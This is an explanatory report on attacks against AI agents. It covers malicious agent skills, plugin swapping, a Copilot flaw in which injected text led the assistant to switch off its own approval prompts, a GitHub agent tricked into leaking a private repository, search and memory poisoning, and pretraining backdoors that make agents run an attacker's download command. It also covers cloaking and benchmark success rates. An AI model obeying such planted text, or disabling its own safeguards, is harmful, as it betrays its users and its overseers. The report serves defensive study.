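Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, 84.2% of them in the main plain-language file and only 8.5% in executable code. About a third of the elements were attempts to mislead the agent or hide instructions from the user. Much of the rest must therefore have been conventional attack steps, such as downloading and running a program, that the attacker wrote out for the agent to perform.

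Searching the text of skills for suspicious phrases also flags many legitimate ones, because they too download tools and read keys. Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious only 3.7% of the skills their first search flagged. Neither the length of the main file nor the skill's name helped separate malicious skills from legitimate ones.

Sometimes the text looks harmless even to a careful reader. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, 82 of which combined a harmless stated purpose with a hidden one. One skill sent the user's questions about investments, including portfolio details, through a server that the attacker controlled. Many legitimate skills also send requests to an outside server, so a reader would have to know who runs this one to recognize the attack.

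Newer scanners use language models to judge what a skill's prose means. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in seven directories, and a manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. Three of the directories already used security checks but still contained 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills. SkillScreen checks the prose and sends skills with high scores to a human reviewer, but it does not cover harmful behavior that is only in the scripts, so a directory would need to check those as well.

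Even a thorough review covers only the version that the reviewer saw. Marketplaces for plugins, another kind of add-on, therefore tie each plugin to one reviewed version of its code. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version but did not check that they had received it, so the owner of a plugin's repository could replace the plugin after the review.

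### Sandboxes and approval

Planted instructions may do little harm if the agent works in a sandbox and asks before it runs commands. The sandbox limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach, whether or not the model detects an attack. A sandbox that blocked outgoing connections, for example, would have prevented the malicious calculator from contacting its author.

This protection is valuable because even the best models sometimes obey planted instructions. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test by the security company PromptArmor, measured how often attacks on office tasks succeeded. The rate was 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The test did not focus on programming, so the rates for coding agents may differ.

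But a sandbox restricts only the actions that pass through it. In the flaw that Microsoft found, the protection covered the agent's commands but not its file-reading tool. The agent may also be able to change its own restrictions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot in which text in an issue or comment could lead the assistant to edit its settings so that it stopped asking for approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval.

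Some attacks need only the access the agent already has. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July 2026 that the security company Noma Labs had tested GitHub's own agent with a politely worded public issue. The issue led the agent to read a private repository and post its contents in a public comment, both of which it had permission to do. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* notes that GitHub had designed the system with planted instructions in mind and advised customers to grant as few permissions as possible. The tested workflow had too many permissions, and the issue's wording bypassed a remaining safeguard.

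A sandbox also cannot make the agent's finished work safe. If the agent adds a malicious package to the shop's checkout page, the sandbox may contain the damage during the task, but the package will run again when the shop publishes the page.

Human approval helps only if someone is there and knows enough to judge the request. When an agent asks to install a package, the developer sees a plausible name and may not know whether the model invented it. An agent that starts automatically when a stranger opens an issue may have nobody to ask. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can give a misleading reason for its request or spread a dangerous action over several steps that each look harmless.

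Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources on attacks against all kinds of agents. They conclude that sandboxes and approval limit the damage but do not keep hostile text out of the context. The sources matched safeguards to attacks in 660 pairs but tested only 278 of those pairs, and the safeguard gave strong protection in 32.

Sandboxing and approval therefore help, but they are not enough by themselves. Microsoft advises companies to treat a workflow as high-risk if it reads public GitHub text and can also access secrets, use file-reading tools or communicate externally. The shop could follow this advice by having one agent answer public issues without any keys and another work on the private code without reading those issues.

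### Public advisories

Some of these flaws receive public advisories, usually as entries in the CVE list, which numbers known product flaws so that users can check whether they need to update. The Copilot flaw is CVE-2025-53773. Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the Claude Code flaw that researchers reached through a GitHub issue, but only after releasing several patches. Liu and colleagues cite 24 CVE entries for code editors with AI features, and Maloyan and Namiot cite more than 30 for the major coding assistants.

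Vendors do not always fix the flaws described in advisories, and some flaws get neither an advisory nor a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the plugin flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. By September 21, 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. When The Next Web reported on GitHub's agent in July, GitHub had not documented the problem, and Noma Labs said that no code change could fix it. Companies using the agent had to learn about the risk elsewhere and reduce its permissions themselves.

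The CVE list is also a poor fit for malicious packages and skills, which are attacks rather than flaws in a product. A public database called OSV records known malware in packages, and Churilov used it to find package names with a history of malware. Removing a skill from a directory prevents new installations from there but does not delete installed copies. A developer who installed one of the 157 skills before January 2026 could still be using it.

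## False content that contains no instruction

An outsider can use false content to steer even an agent that never obeys planted instructions, because the agent has to rely on some of what it reads. An agent that accepted nothing on a shop's page could not report the price of a kettle. The agent never handles the kettle, so its only information about it comes from what other people wrote and from its model's training.

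False content can reach an agent through pages it finds in a search while working, entries saved in its memory from an earlier session, or the text developers used to train its model. Researchers call it poisoning when someone deliberately puts false or harmful material into any of these sources.

### Orders and evidence compared

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (June 2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted evidence. They gave search agents 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one to three of the top ten search results with pages promoting a product or service the attacker had chosen. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service.

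| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| The same hidden text, worded as a fact | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False summary in the search results | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

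The top two rows are the fairest comparison, because the text was hidden in the same places and only its wording changed. The order, in the first row, worked in two of 572 runs. Chen and colleagues argue that developers have trained models to refuse orders from outside, but a false study or review contains no order to refuse. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore change only the first row, where the success rate is already close to zero.

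The choice of model mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product in 264 attacks, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacks and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. These rates apply only when the attacker's pages have already reached the top results, which may be the hardest part of a real attack. But they also leave out partial effects. When the attack with the chain of citations failed, the answer still moved noticeably toward the attacker's claim in 15% of cases.

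### How a search selects what the agent reads

Before a web page can influence an answer, it has to get through several steps:

1. The model turns the user's request into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks for pages that match and ranks them.
3. The agent receives a short list, often of ten results, each with a title, an address and a brief summary.
4. The agent opens some of the pages, and the harness adds their text to the context.
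5. The model writes its answer from that text and from what it already knows.

Many companies also let agents search company documents. Dehghantanha describes a program that converts the query into a list of numbers, finds stored passages whose numbers are close to the query's, and adds those passages to the agent's context. Neither kind of search checks whether a passage is true.

Search results are easiest to fill with false pages when a topic has few sources, because the list always has about ten places. An attacker targeting searches for the best electric kettle competes with thousands of established pages. But if the user asks about the safety of a kettle that went on sale last week, there may be only three accurate pages, and seven false ones could fill the rest of the list. The AI model is also unlikely to have enough information about a new kettle to detect the falsehood. Researchers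 call such gaps data voids. Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit them by spreading a story through fringe outlets until AI systems reinforce it by summarizing it.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, then asked agents questions that they could answer only by searching these articles, not from the models' own knowledge. When one false article was placed at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and the agent could search and read as much as it needed. The agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. All six models tested came from OpenAI and are now old, but the setting was easier than a real data void because several independent articles supported each true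 answer.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. One of its English-language sites, for example, had about 955 visitors a month. Some researchers therefore concluded that the network aims its articles at AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

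*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, March 2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, October 2025) reported a very different figure from a separate test run in April.

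| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The chatbots linked to the network about as often in both tests, so the results differ mostly in how the chatbots handled the claims. The way the testers asked their questions probably explains much of this difference. NewsGuard's example is "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots went along with it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its questions as a user trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting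 around the chatbot's safeguards. It counted an answer as misinformation even when the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning.

Five percent is therefore the better guide to how often neutral questions on these topics would have produced false answers in spring 2025. But people who have heard a rumor often ask about it as if it were true, and NewsGuard's figure includes such questions. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users received false answers, because both tests asked only about topics the network had published on.

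Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids and see little evidence of successful grooming. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, never produced a link to the network. All 34 links came from narrower questions, mostly about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the false claim, though about a third of the others presented it as one side of conflicting reports. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at data voids. They consider it unlikely because the network translates everything it can find, whether or not other outlets have covered it.

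The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill some data voids without aiming at them, and the user gets the same false answer either way. Which explanation is right matters more for choosing a remedy. If the problem is a shortage of good sources, news organizations and search engines can help by covering neglected topics. Blocking the sites is less promising because, as NewsGuard points out, the network keeps adding domains and the outlets it copies still carry the same stories.

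Neither test resolves the original fear about training data either. A link in an answer shows that the chatbot found the page through a search, but it is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

### Entries that stay in memory

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preference for formal emails, and load them into later conversations. Ending a session normally clears a hostile page from the context, but the assistant reloads a false memory entry in each later session.

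Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant such entries. Their websites had a button for summarizing an article with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was available, so a company needed no expertise to try this.

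The request is an instruction that reaches the assistant through the user's own chat box, but it leaves only a slanted statement in the assistant's memory that a certain company is reliable. Months later, the assistant may treat that statement as something the user believes. If a kettle maker had planted it, the user's shopping agent might favor that company's products without reading any hostile text that day. Microsoft adds that trust in a website can extend to the comments strangers leave on it.

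Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many produced a saved entry or changed a recommendation. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports of such behavior in Copilot. Most assistants let users view and delete saved entries, but users have little reason to look until something seems wrong. The problem would be much easier to spot if assistants asked before saving an entry and recorded which link or page it came from.

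### Falsehoods in training data

Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and post-training uses a smaller, selected collection to turn the model into a useful assistant. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could tamper with pretraining data. Some public collections were only lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy a lapsed domain on the list and supply any text they liked. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the 2023 study estimated an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

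Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained 72 models, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, and found that 100 were too few. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

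The researchers planted a backdoor, a very narrow behavior in which the model acts normally until it meets a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. The figure of 250 documents may not apply to false beliefs at all, because a false claim about a well-known brand has to compete with everything else written about the brand, while no honest document mentions an invented trigger.

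Two studies from 2026 come closer to the question of belief. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, first estimated how often text posted in public comments would reach a training collection. They multiplied the chances of getting through each stage:

0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

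At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the collection. Automated posting makes that feasible, but the researchers simulated the comments and did not test whether real websites would block them.

They then trained models on text that favored one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned text raised the preference for the favored brand by about 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2 to 3 points remained after post-training. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

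*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the opposite trend, with the largest model more vulnerable than the smallest. The poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, looked like ordinary technical writing but falsely stated that a certain command belonged with file paths containing a particular company's name. The command would download and run an attacker's program. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests containing such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When requests contained no such path, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

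The two studies may differ because of what their clean post-training data covered. Graf and colleagues' data taught the models how to answer people's questions, which could easily weaken a slight preference for a brand. Hu and colleagues' data presumably contained nothing about their invented rule, so it gave the models no reason to unlearn it. Both teams used models far smaller than those people now use as agents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% also requires a lot of text, about 100 million tokens in Hu and colleagues' experiment, although the attack occasionally worked at a rate 200 times lower.

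Filters are a weak defense against false but well-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that published poisoning attacks pass the usual quality filters about as often as comparable clean text. It also reports that the public training dataset FineWeb contained a page of machine-generated junk meant to trap web crawlers. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false claims about brands. Developers can also exclude known sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data.

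None of these studies identifies a commercial model that someone has poisoned in this way.

### Comparing sources

An agent can compare several pages, so honest reviews of a kettle should contradict a single false one. Comparison is a good defense when the sources are independent. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether the kettle failed a safety test. If three independent sources all say that it did, the chance that all three are wrong is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, the chance is still one in ten, and reading more copies doesn't reduce it.

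Agents seem to recognize copies only when they are obvious. On Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same page up to three times barely changed the attack success rate. But when the pages looked like different kinds of source, the rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three, even though one person could have written them all. The most successful attack in their study used pages that openly cited one another, so an agent that followed the citations would have found a single origin.

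False content also gets copied without an attacker's help. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles, notes that X users add to posts, and chatbots' answers. An agent that checked a claim in several of these places could count the same network more than once.

Telling agents to be more careful helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues added instructions to examine sources, check them against one another and watch for injected text, the attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Even without such instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often detected that pages seemed coordinated and answered from the other pages.

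But a model that is wary of false content can also reject true content. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, using only genuine search results, it denied in eight of ten cases that OpenClaw or such add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions well. When three false pages then promoted an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the user the command to install it. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, but there it seldom searched and seems to have relied on its training data, which would have been little help with products this new.

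Models sometimes rely on false claims even when they can recognize them as false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) used misleading texts that several models had consistently classified as misleading when asked, yet research agents still adopted the texts' conclusions in finished reports. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five models on false notices that called for harmful actions. Having the models rate a notice's credibility before acting reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. However, changes that made models better at telling true notices from false ones did not consistently make their actions safer.

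Comparing sources works best when the attacker cannot control at least one of them, such as the real DeBank site in Zscaler's test. A shopping agent that reads that a product failed a safety test could look for a recall on the regulator's website, where a rival seller cannot post. Many questions have no such independent source, such as which of two safe kettles is better. To answer them, the agent would have to work out who runs each site and where a claim first appeared, and do this again for every new question, while the attacker has to write his pages only once.

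## Why hostile content is hard to remove from an open internet

Nobody can delete hostile pages at their source across the whole web, and whoever wrote a deleted page can usually replace it easily. Agents therefore have to judge for themselves whether a page is hostile.

### Publishing without permission

Anyone can rent a domain name, join a forum or upload code, and in most cases nobody reviews the text before it appears. Private accounts are nearly as open, because a stranger who knows someone's email address can send them emails, documents and calendar invitations. Google (2025) lists all three among the places where planted instructions arrive.

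An AI agent can retrieve a single planted page even when it is surrounded by a large amount of honest material. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added one false document, presented as describing the best method for a certain task, to a collection of more than 10,000. When they asked a research agent for the best method, it retrieved the false document in all 100 trials. The researchers knew the question in advance, but an attacker can also guess what people will ask, such as which kettle is best.

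A platform can delete a post, a hosting company can drop a customer, a registry can suspend a domain name, and a court can order companies in its country to remove content. Each action usually affects only one copy or address, and the author can publish the same text elsewhere within minutes. A search engine can drop a page from its results, but an agent can still reach the page by following a link.

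### Strangers' words on trusted sites

Many well-known sites consist largely of strangers' posts, so an agent that reads only those sites can still encounter hostile content. Li and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tested how an attacker could use such sites. The trials they counted used Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent released in October 2024 that operates a computer for its user.

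The researchers made up a fictional refrigerator so that real shoppers would be unlikely to find their Reddit posts about it, and built a website for it. They also gave the agent a credit card number and an address to protect. In each trial, the agent started from a Reddit post that directed it to the refrigerator's website, which had a form to collect the card details.

The agent gave them away in 10 of 10 trials. When the researchers gave the agent the website's address directly, it did so in none of 10. Two further attacks that started from Reddit also succeeded in all 10 trials each. In one, the agent ran a file from a deliberately suspicious website. In the other, it sent emails from the user's account asking a parent for money or card details.

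Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on agents' trust in established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit posts also included an instruction to visit the site, while the direct trials began with only a link. The instruction could explain some or all of the difference in results. The simplest posts, with no pictures and hardly any reason given for the visit, worked best, which suggests that the instruction mattered. Testing the same text on an unknown site would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the platform.

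Because the trials began at the post, they did not measure how often an agent would find such a post by searching. The results also come from a single agent that is now about two years old. A second agent, MultiOn, had failed in early tests, but its maker took it offline before the researchers began counting.

The success rates are out of date, but attackers can still use links on a trusted site to lead agents to a hostile one. This also makes moderation harder, because the most harmful text never appears on Reddit. A moderator who checks the post sees a recommendation with a link to a page on a server that Reddit does not control.

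### Pages that change after a check

A site's owner can change a page after a scanner has approved it, just as a plugin's owner could replace code that a marketplace had already reviewed.

Rechecking pages after every change is impractical because most web pages change constantly for innocent reasons, such as rotating headlines, new advertisements or a display of the current time. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from popular sites several times within a minute or two, using the same browser settings. A simple comparison of two copies would have flagged 7.2% of the sites as different. A scanner that treated every change as suspicious would therefore keep raising false alarms.

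### Cloaking

A site that cloaks shows different pages to different visitors, so it can serve hostile content to an agent without waiting for a check to finish. Software normally sends its name, such as ChatGPT-User, when it requests a page. The server can use that name, the visitor's network address or technical details of the connection to choose which page to send.

In October 2025, CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* reported that, in one test, the security company SPLX built a website for an invented designer and showed people an ordinary biography but AI crawlers a hostile one. In a second test, AI models scored five invented job applicants. The applicant with the weakest public page served an inflated résumé to AI visitors and finished 10 points ahead of the next candidate.

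Spammers have long used cloaking to deceive search engines, showing the search engine one page and sending people who clicked to another. Those visitors could notice that something was wrong. When the target is an agent, no person reads the cloaked page. A user who doubts the agent's answer and opens the link finds the normal page, and may then assume that the AI made the answer up, as SPLX's Ivan Vlahov told CyberScoop.

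Chen, Chen and Karray checked 4,705 of the most popular sites for cloaking in October 2026. They requested each page under 15 names and compared the results with an ordinary browser's copy. They fetched the browser's copy three times to measure how much the page changed between visits. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User received the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. An unknown research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites, so most of the alterations were not aimed at AI.

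Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was addressed to AI systems and missing from the version they sent to browsers. Two were documentation for coding agents, one was an introduction for AI readers, and one was an advertisement. None looks like an attempt to steal from the user.

These figures probably understate cloaking by criminals, because a fake shop registered last week would not be on a list of popular sites. The researchers also sent their requests from their own network addresses. AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, so a site could show its altered page only to genuine agents. Many sites do seem to distinguish genuine agents from imitations. When the researchers had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been denied, it received 77% of them. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their count of altered pages as a lower bound.

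The advertisement came from a news publisher, unnamed in the study, and it matches reports about *Time* magazine. Digiday reported in July 2026 that *Time* was serving AI agents ads written as questions and answers and labeled as sponsored. According to Marketing Brew, the ads go to about 70 agents and bots that *Time* allows on its site.

*Time* has been fairly open about this, but API Evangelist (2026) points out that the label can get lost. Many AI systems cut a long page into pieces and retrieve only the relevant ones. A piece from the middle of the advertisement would contain the advertiser's claims and list *Time* as the source, but without the label.

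### Why a good detector would mostly be wrong

Suppose a company scanned the whole web for planted instructions anyway. Even an excellent detector would mostly flag clean pages, because pages with planted instructions are so rare. Khodayari and colleagues found about 9,700 of them in 1.2 billion, or 8 per million. If a detector caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pages, the result would be:

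- Correct alarms: 0.99 × 9,700 ≈ 9,600
- False alarms: 0.001 × 1,200,000,000 ≈ 1,200,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9,600 ÷ 1,209,600 ≈ 0.8%

A reviewer would have to look at about 125 clean pages for every planted instruction. Catching all the planted instructions instead of 99% would barely change that ratio, which depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags clean pages and how common planted instructions are in the pages it scans. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct for a detector that catches 99% of planted instructions.

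| Pages with planted instructions | 0.1% of clean pages flagged | 0.01% flagged | 0.001% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |
| 80 per million | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound, because the search missed instructions that were reworded, cloaked or placed in images. If the true figure were ten times higher, 7% of the first detector's alarms would be correct. But many of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues counted only try to confuse scrapers or protect personal details. A company looking only for attacks on users would have fewer pages to find, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

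Scanning only a riskier set of pages makes a much larger share of alarms correct. If, for illustration, one in 100 newly registered sites offering software downloads carried a planted instruction, nine out of ten alarms on those sites would be correct. Nobody seems to have measured the actual rate. Scanning only these sites would also miss a planted review on a well-known shop's page.

Khodayari and colleagues kept false alarms very low by searching for known phrases, but an attacker can avoid such a search by rewording. The search flagged 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 (48%) were correctly flagged. It wrongly flagged only about nine clean pages per million, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the first calculation. A detector that analyzed meaning would find more attacks but would probably also flag more clean pages.

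Willison argues that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is practically worthless, because an attacker will keep looking for one that gets through, and a single success can be enough to steal private data. This argument is strong when someone is targeting a particular person or company, but weaker for bulk attacks, where stopping 99% would prevent most of the harm.

The harm from a detector's false alarms depends on how the detector is used. An agent that skipped one clean page in a thousand would rarely inconvenience its user, but a search engine that used the same detector to delist pages would remove 1.2 million harmless ones. A detector too inaccurate for cleaning up the web can therefore still be useful when an agent is about to read a page. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the company already scans all untrusted content that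 enters its browser agent's context.

### Judging what a text is for

Human reviewers could sort through the alarms, but they would often have to guess the author's intent, as with the tutorials that quote real attacks. Models still make many mistakes at this. In the cloaking study, a small language model marked text on 177 sites as written for AI systems, sponsored or giving instructions to AI. Most of that text was sign-in prompts or notices that the site had blocked the visitor. The researchers had to review the results by hand to arrive at their four sites.

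Site owners also have good reasons to address AI visitors. Chen and colleagues found llms.txt files on 17% of the 6,648 popular domains they could reach. The owners of about 70 sites used the file to tell AI how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend.

In a test of 118 questions about 59 sites, including these requests made answers follow them about 7 percentage points more often. Warning the model that the text was untrusted barely changed this difference.

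A kettle maker might publish a file that recommends its own kettle to anyone who asks for a good one. Shoppers know to be skeptical when a salesperson does this, but a shopper who gets the recommendation from her agent may not know where it came from. Some people would call the file marketing and others manipulation, and a scanner cannot settle the question from the words alone. Google makes a similar point about sites that ask AI systems to add context to a summary, a request that would become malicious if the context were false or sent readers to another site.

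### What reduced spam and phishing

Open networks have had similar problems before. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that white text on a white background was a trick for improving search rankings 25 years ago. Spam and phishing still exist, but the large mail and search companies filter them well enough that most people use their services every day without much trouble. This is a good reason not to conclude that agents can never use the open web safely.

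False alarms are a much smaller problem for email filters. If half of all incoming messages are spam, the detector whose alarms were right 0.8% of the time on the web would be right 99.9% of the time. A mail company also handles every message before the recipient sees it and can notice when thousands of people receive the same one. Technical standards let it check which domain a message came from, so a domain can build a good or bad reputation. Recipients report spam the filter misses and can recover good messages from the spam folder.

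Search companies reduced spam mainly by making it less profitable. A spam page can stay online, but it earns little if it ranks too low for anyone to find. Vlahov told CyberScoop that Google removes cloaked pages from its results, while OpenAI's terms did not explicitly forbid cloaking in October 2025.

Researchers also found efficient ways to detect cloaking. *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006) describes a method that fetches a page once as a crawler and once as a browser, compares the two copies, and downloads two more only if they look suspicious. In a test on hand-labeled pages, 93% of the pages it flagged were cloaked, and it found 85% of all the cloaked pages. Cloaking continued nonetheless, and ten years later *Cloak of Visibility*, by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, described increasingly sophisticated techniques that hid malicious sites from security crawlers.

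Browsers warn people about known phishing addresses, and advertising companies block ads that lead to them. Netcraft's *Uncloaking Fake Search Ads* explains that these companies can easily find fake ads that openly show a malicious address, but that cloaked ads are harder to catch.

New products do not automatically have such protections. In October 2025, the security company LayerX told CyberScoop that OpenAI's Atlas browser had no meaningful defense against phishing and left its users up to 90% more vulnerable than users of Chrome or Edge. LayerX sells browser security, so the figure deserves some caution.

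Mail and search companies reduced how many people hostile content reached and how much money it made, without removing it from the internet. Companies that run agents could do some of the same, since they and the search engines they use handle much of what agents read. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest that an AI search service should also fetch each page the way an ordinary browser would and flag any text that appears only in the version served to AI.

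Some of what worked against spam will be harder to repeat against hostile web content. People report spam because they see it, but an agent's user usually never sees the page that misled the agent. Most spam also has to go out in huge numbers to be profitable, which makes it easier to recognize, while a planted page can be profitable if it misleads one agent with access to a large account. Google runs one of the largest mail services, yet Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

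*Phishing for Agents*, an article about the Columbia experiment, argues that programming agents to resist such tricks should be easier than training most people to do so. Li and colleagues respond to the comparison with phishing by arguing that their simple attacks reliably fooled agents but would not have fooled most people, and that attackers could automate them. The attacks did reliably fool the agent they tested, but developers have since made their models much more resistant. A company that improves its model can protect all its users at once, but an attacker who finds a text that works on that model can also use it against all of them.

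## How well agents resist, and how design limits the damage

Planted instructions work much less often against the best models of 2026 than against those of 2025, but the published success rates are easy to misread because tests measure them differently. The attacker gets a single attempt in one test and two hundred in another. Some tests count every run in which the agent starts to follow the attacker, while others count only completed thefts. A rate can also describe the model alone or with extra safeguards.

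### One attempt and many

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark of planted instructions with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. People competed to make models do irreversible harm in 28 scenarios, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The benchmark reuses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5, when the model had no added safeguards, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15.

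If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For Opus 5 this gives 1 − 0.998<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.0%, which is higher than the 2.0% in the card. Rounding could explain part of the gap, since a single-attempt rate shown as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, but even that rate would give 2.2%.

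The rest of the gap probably arises because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If 99 of 100 scenarios never fail and one fails in 20% of attempts, the average failure rate for a single attempt is 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the weak scenario will almost certainly fail at least once, but the others never will, so the average rises only to about 1%. It would rise to 3.0% if every scenario failed in 0.2% of attempts.

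The difference grows with the number of attempts. The table includes two older results, one for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and one for Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a computer through its screen, from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
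| Claude Opus 4.8, same test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, February 2026 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

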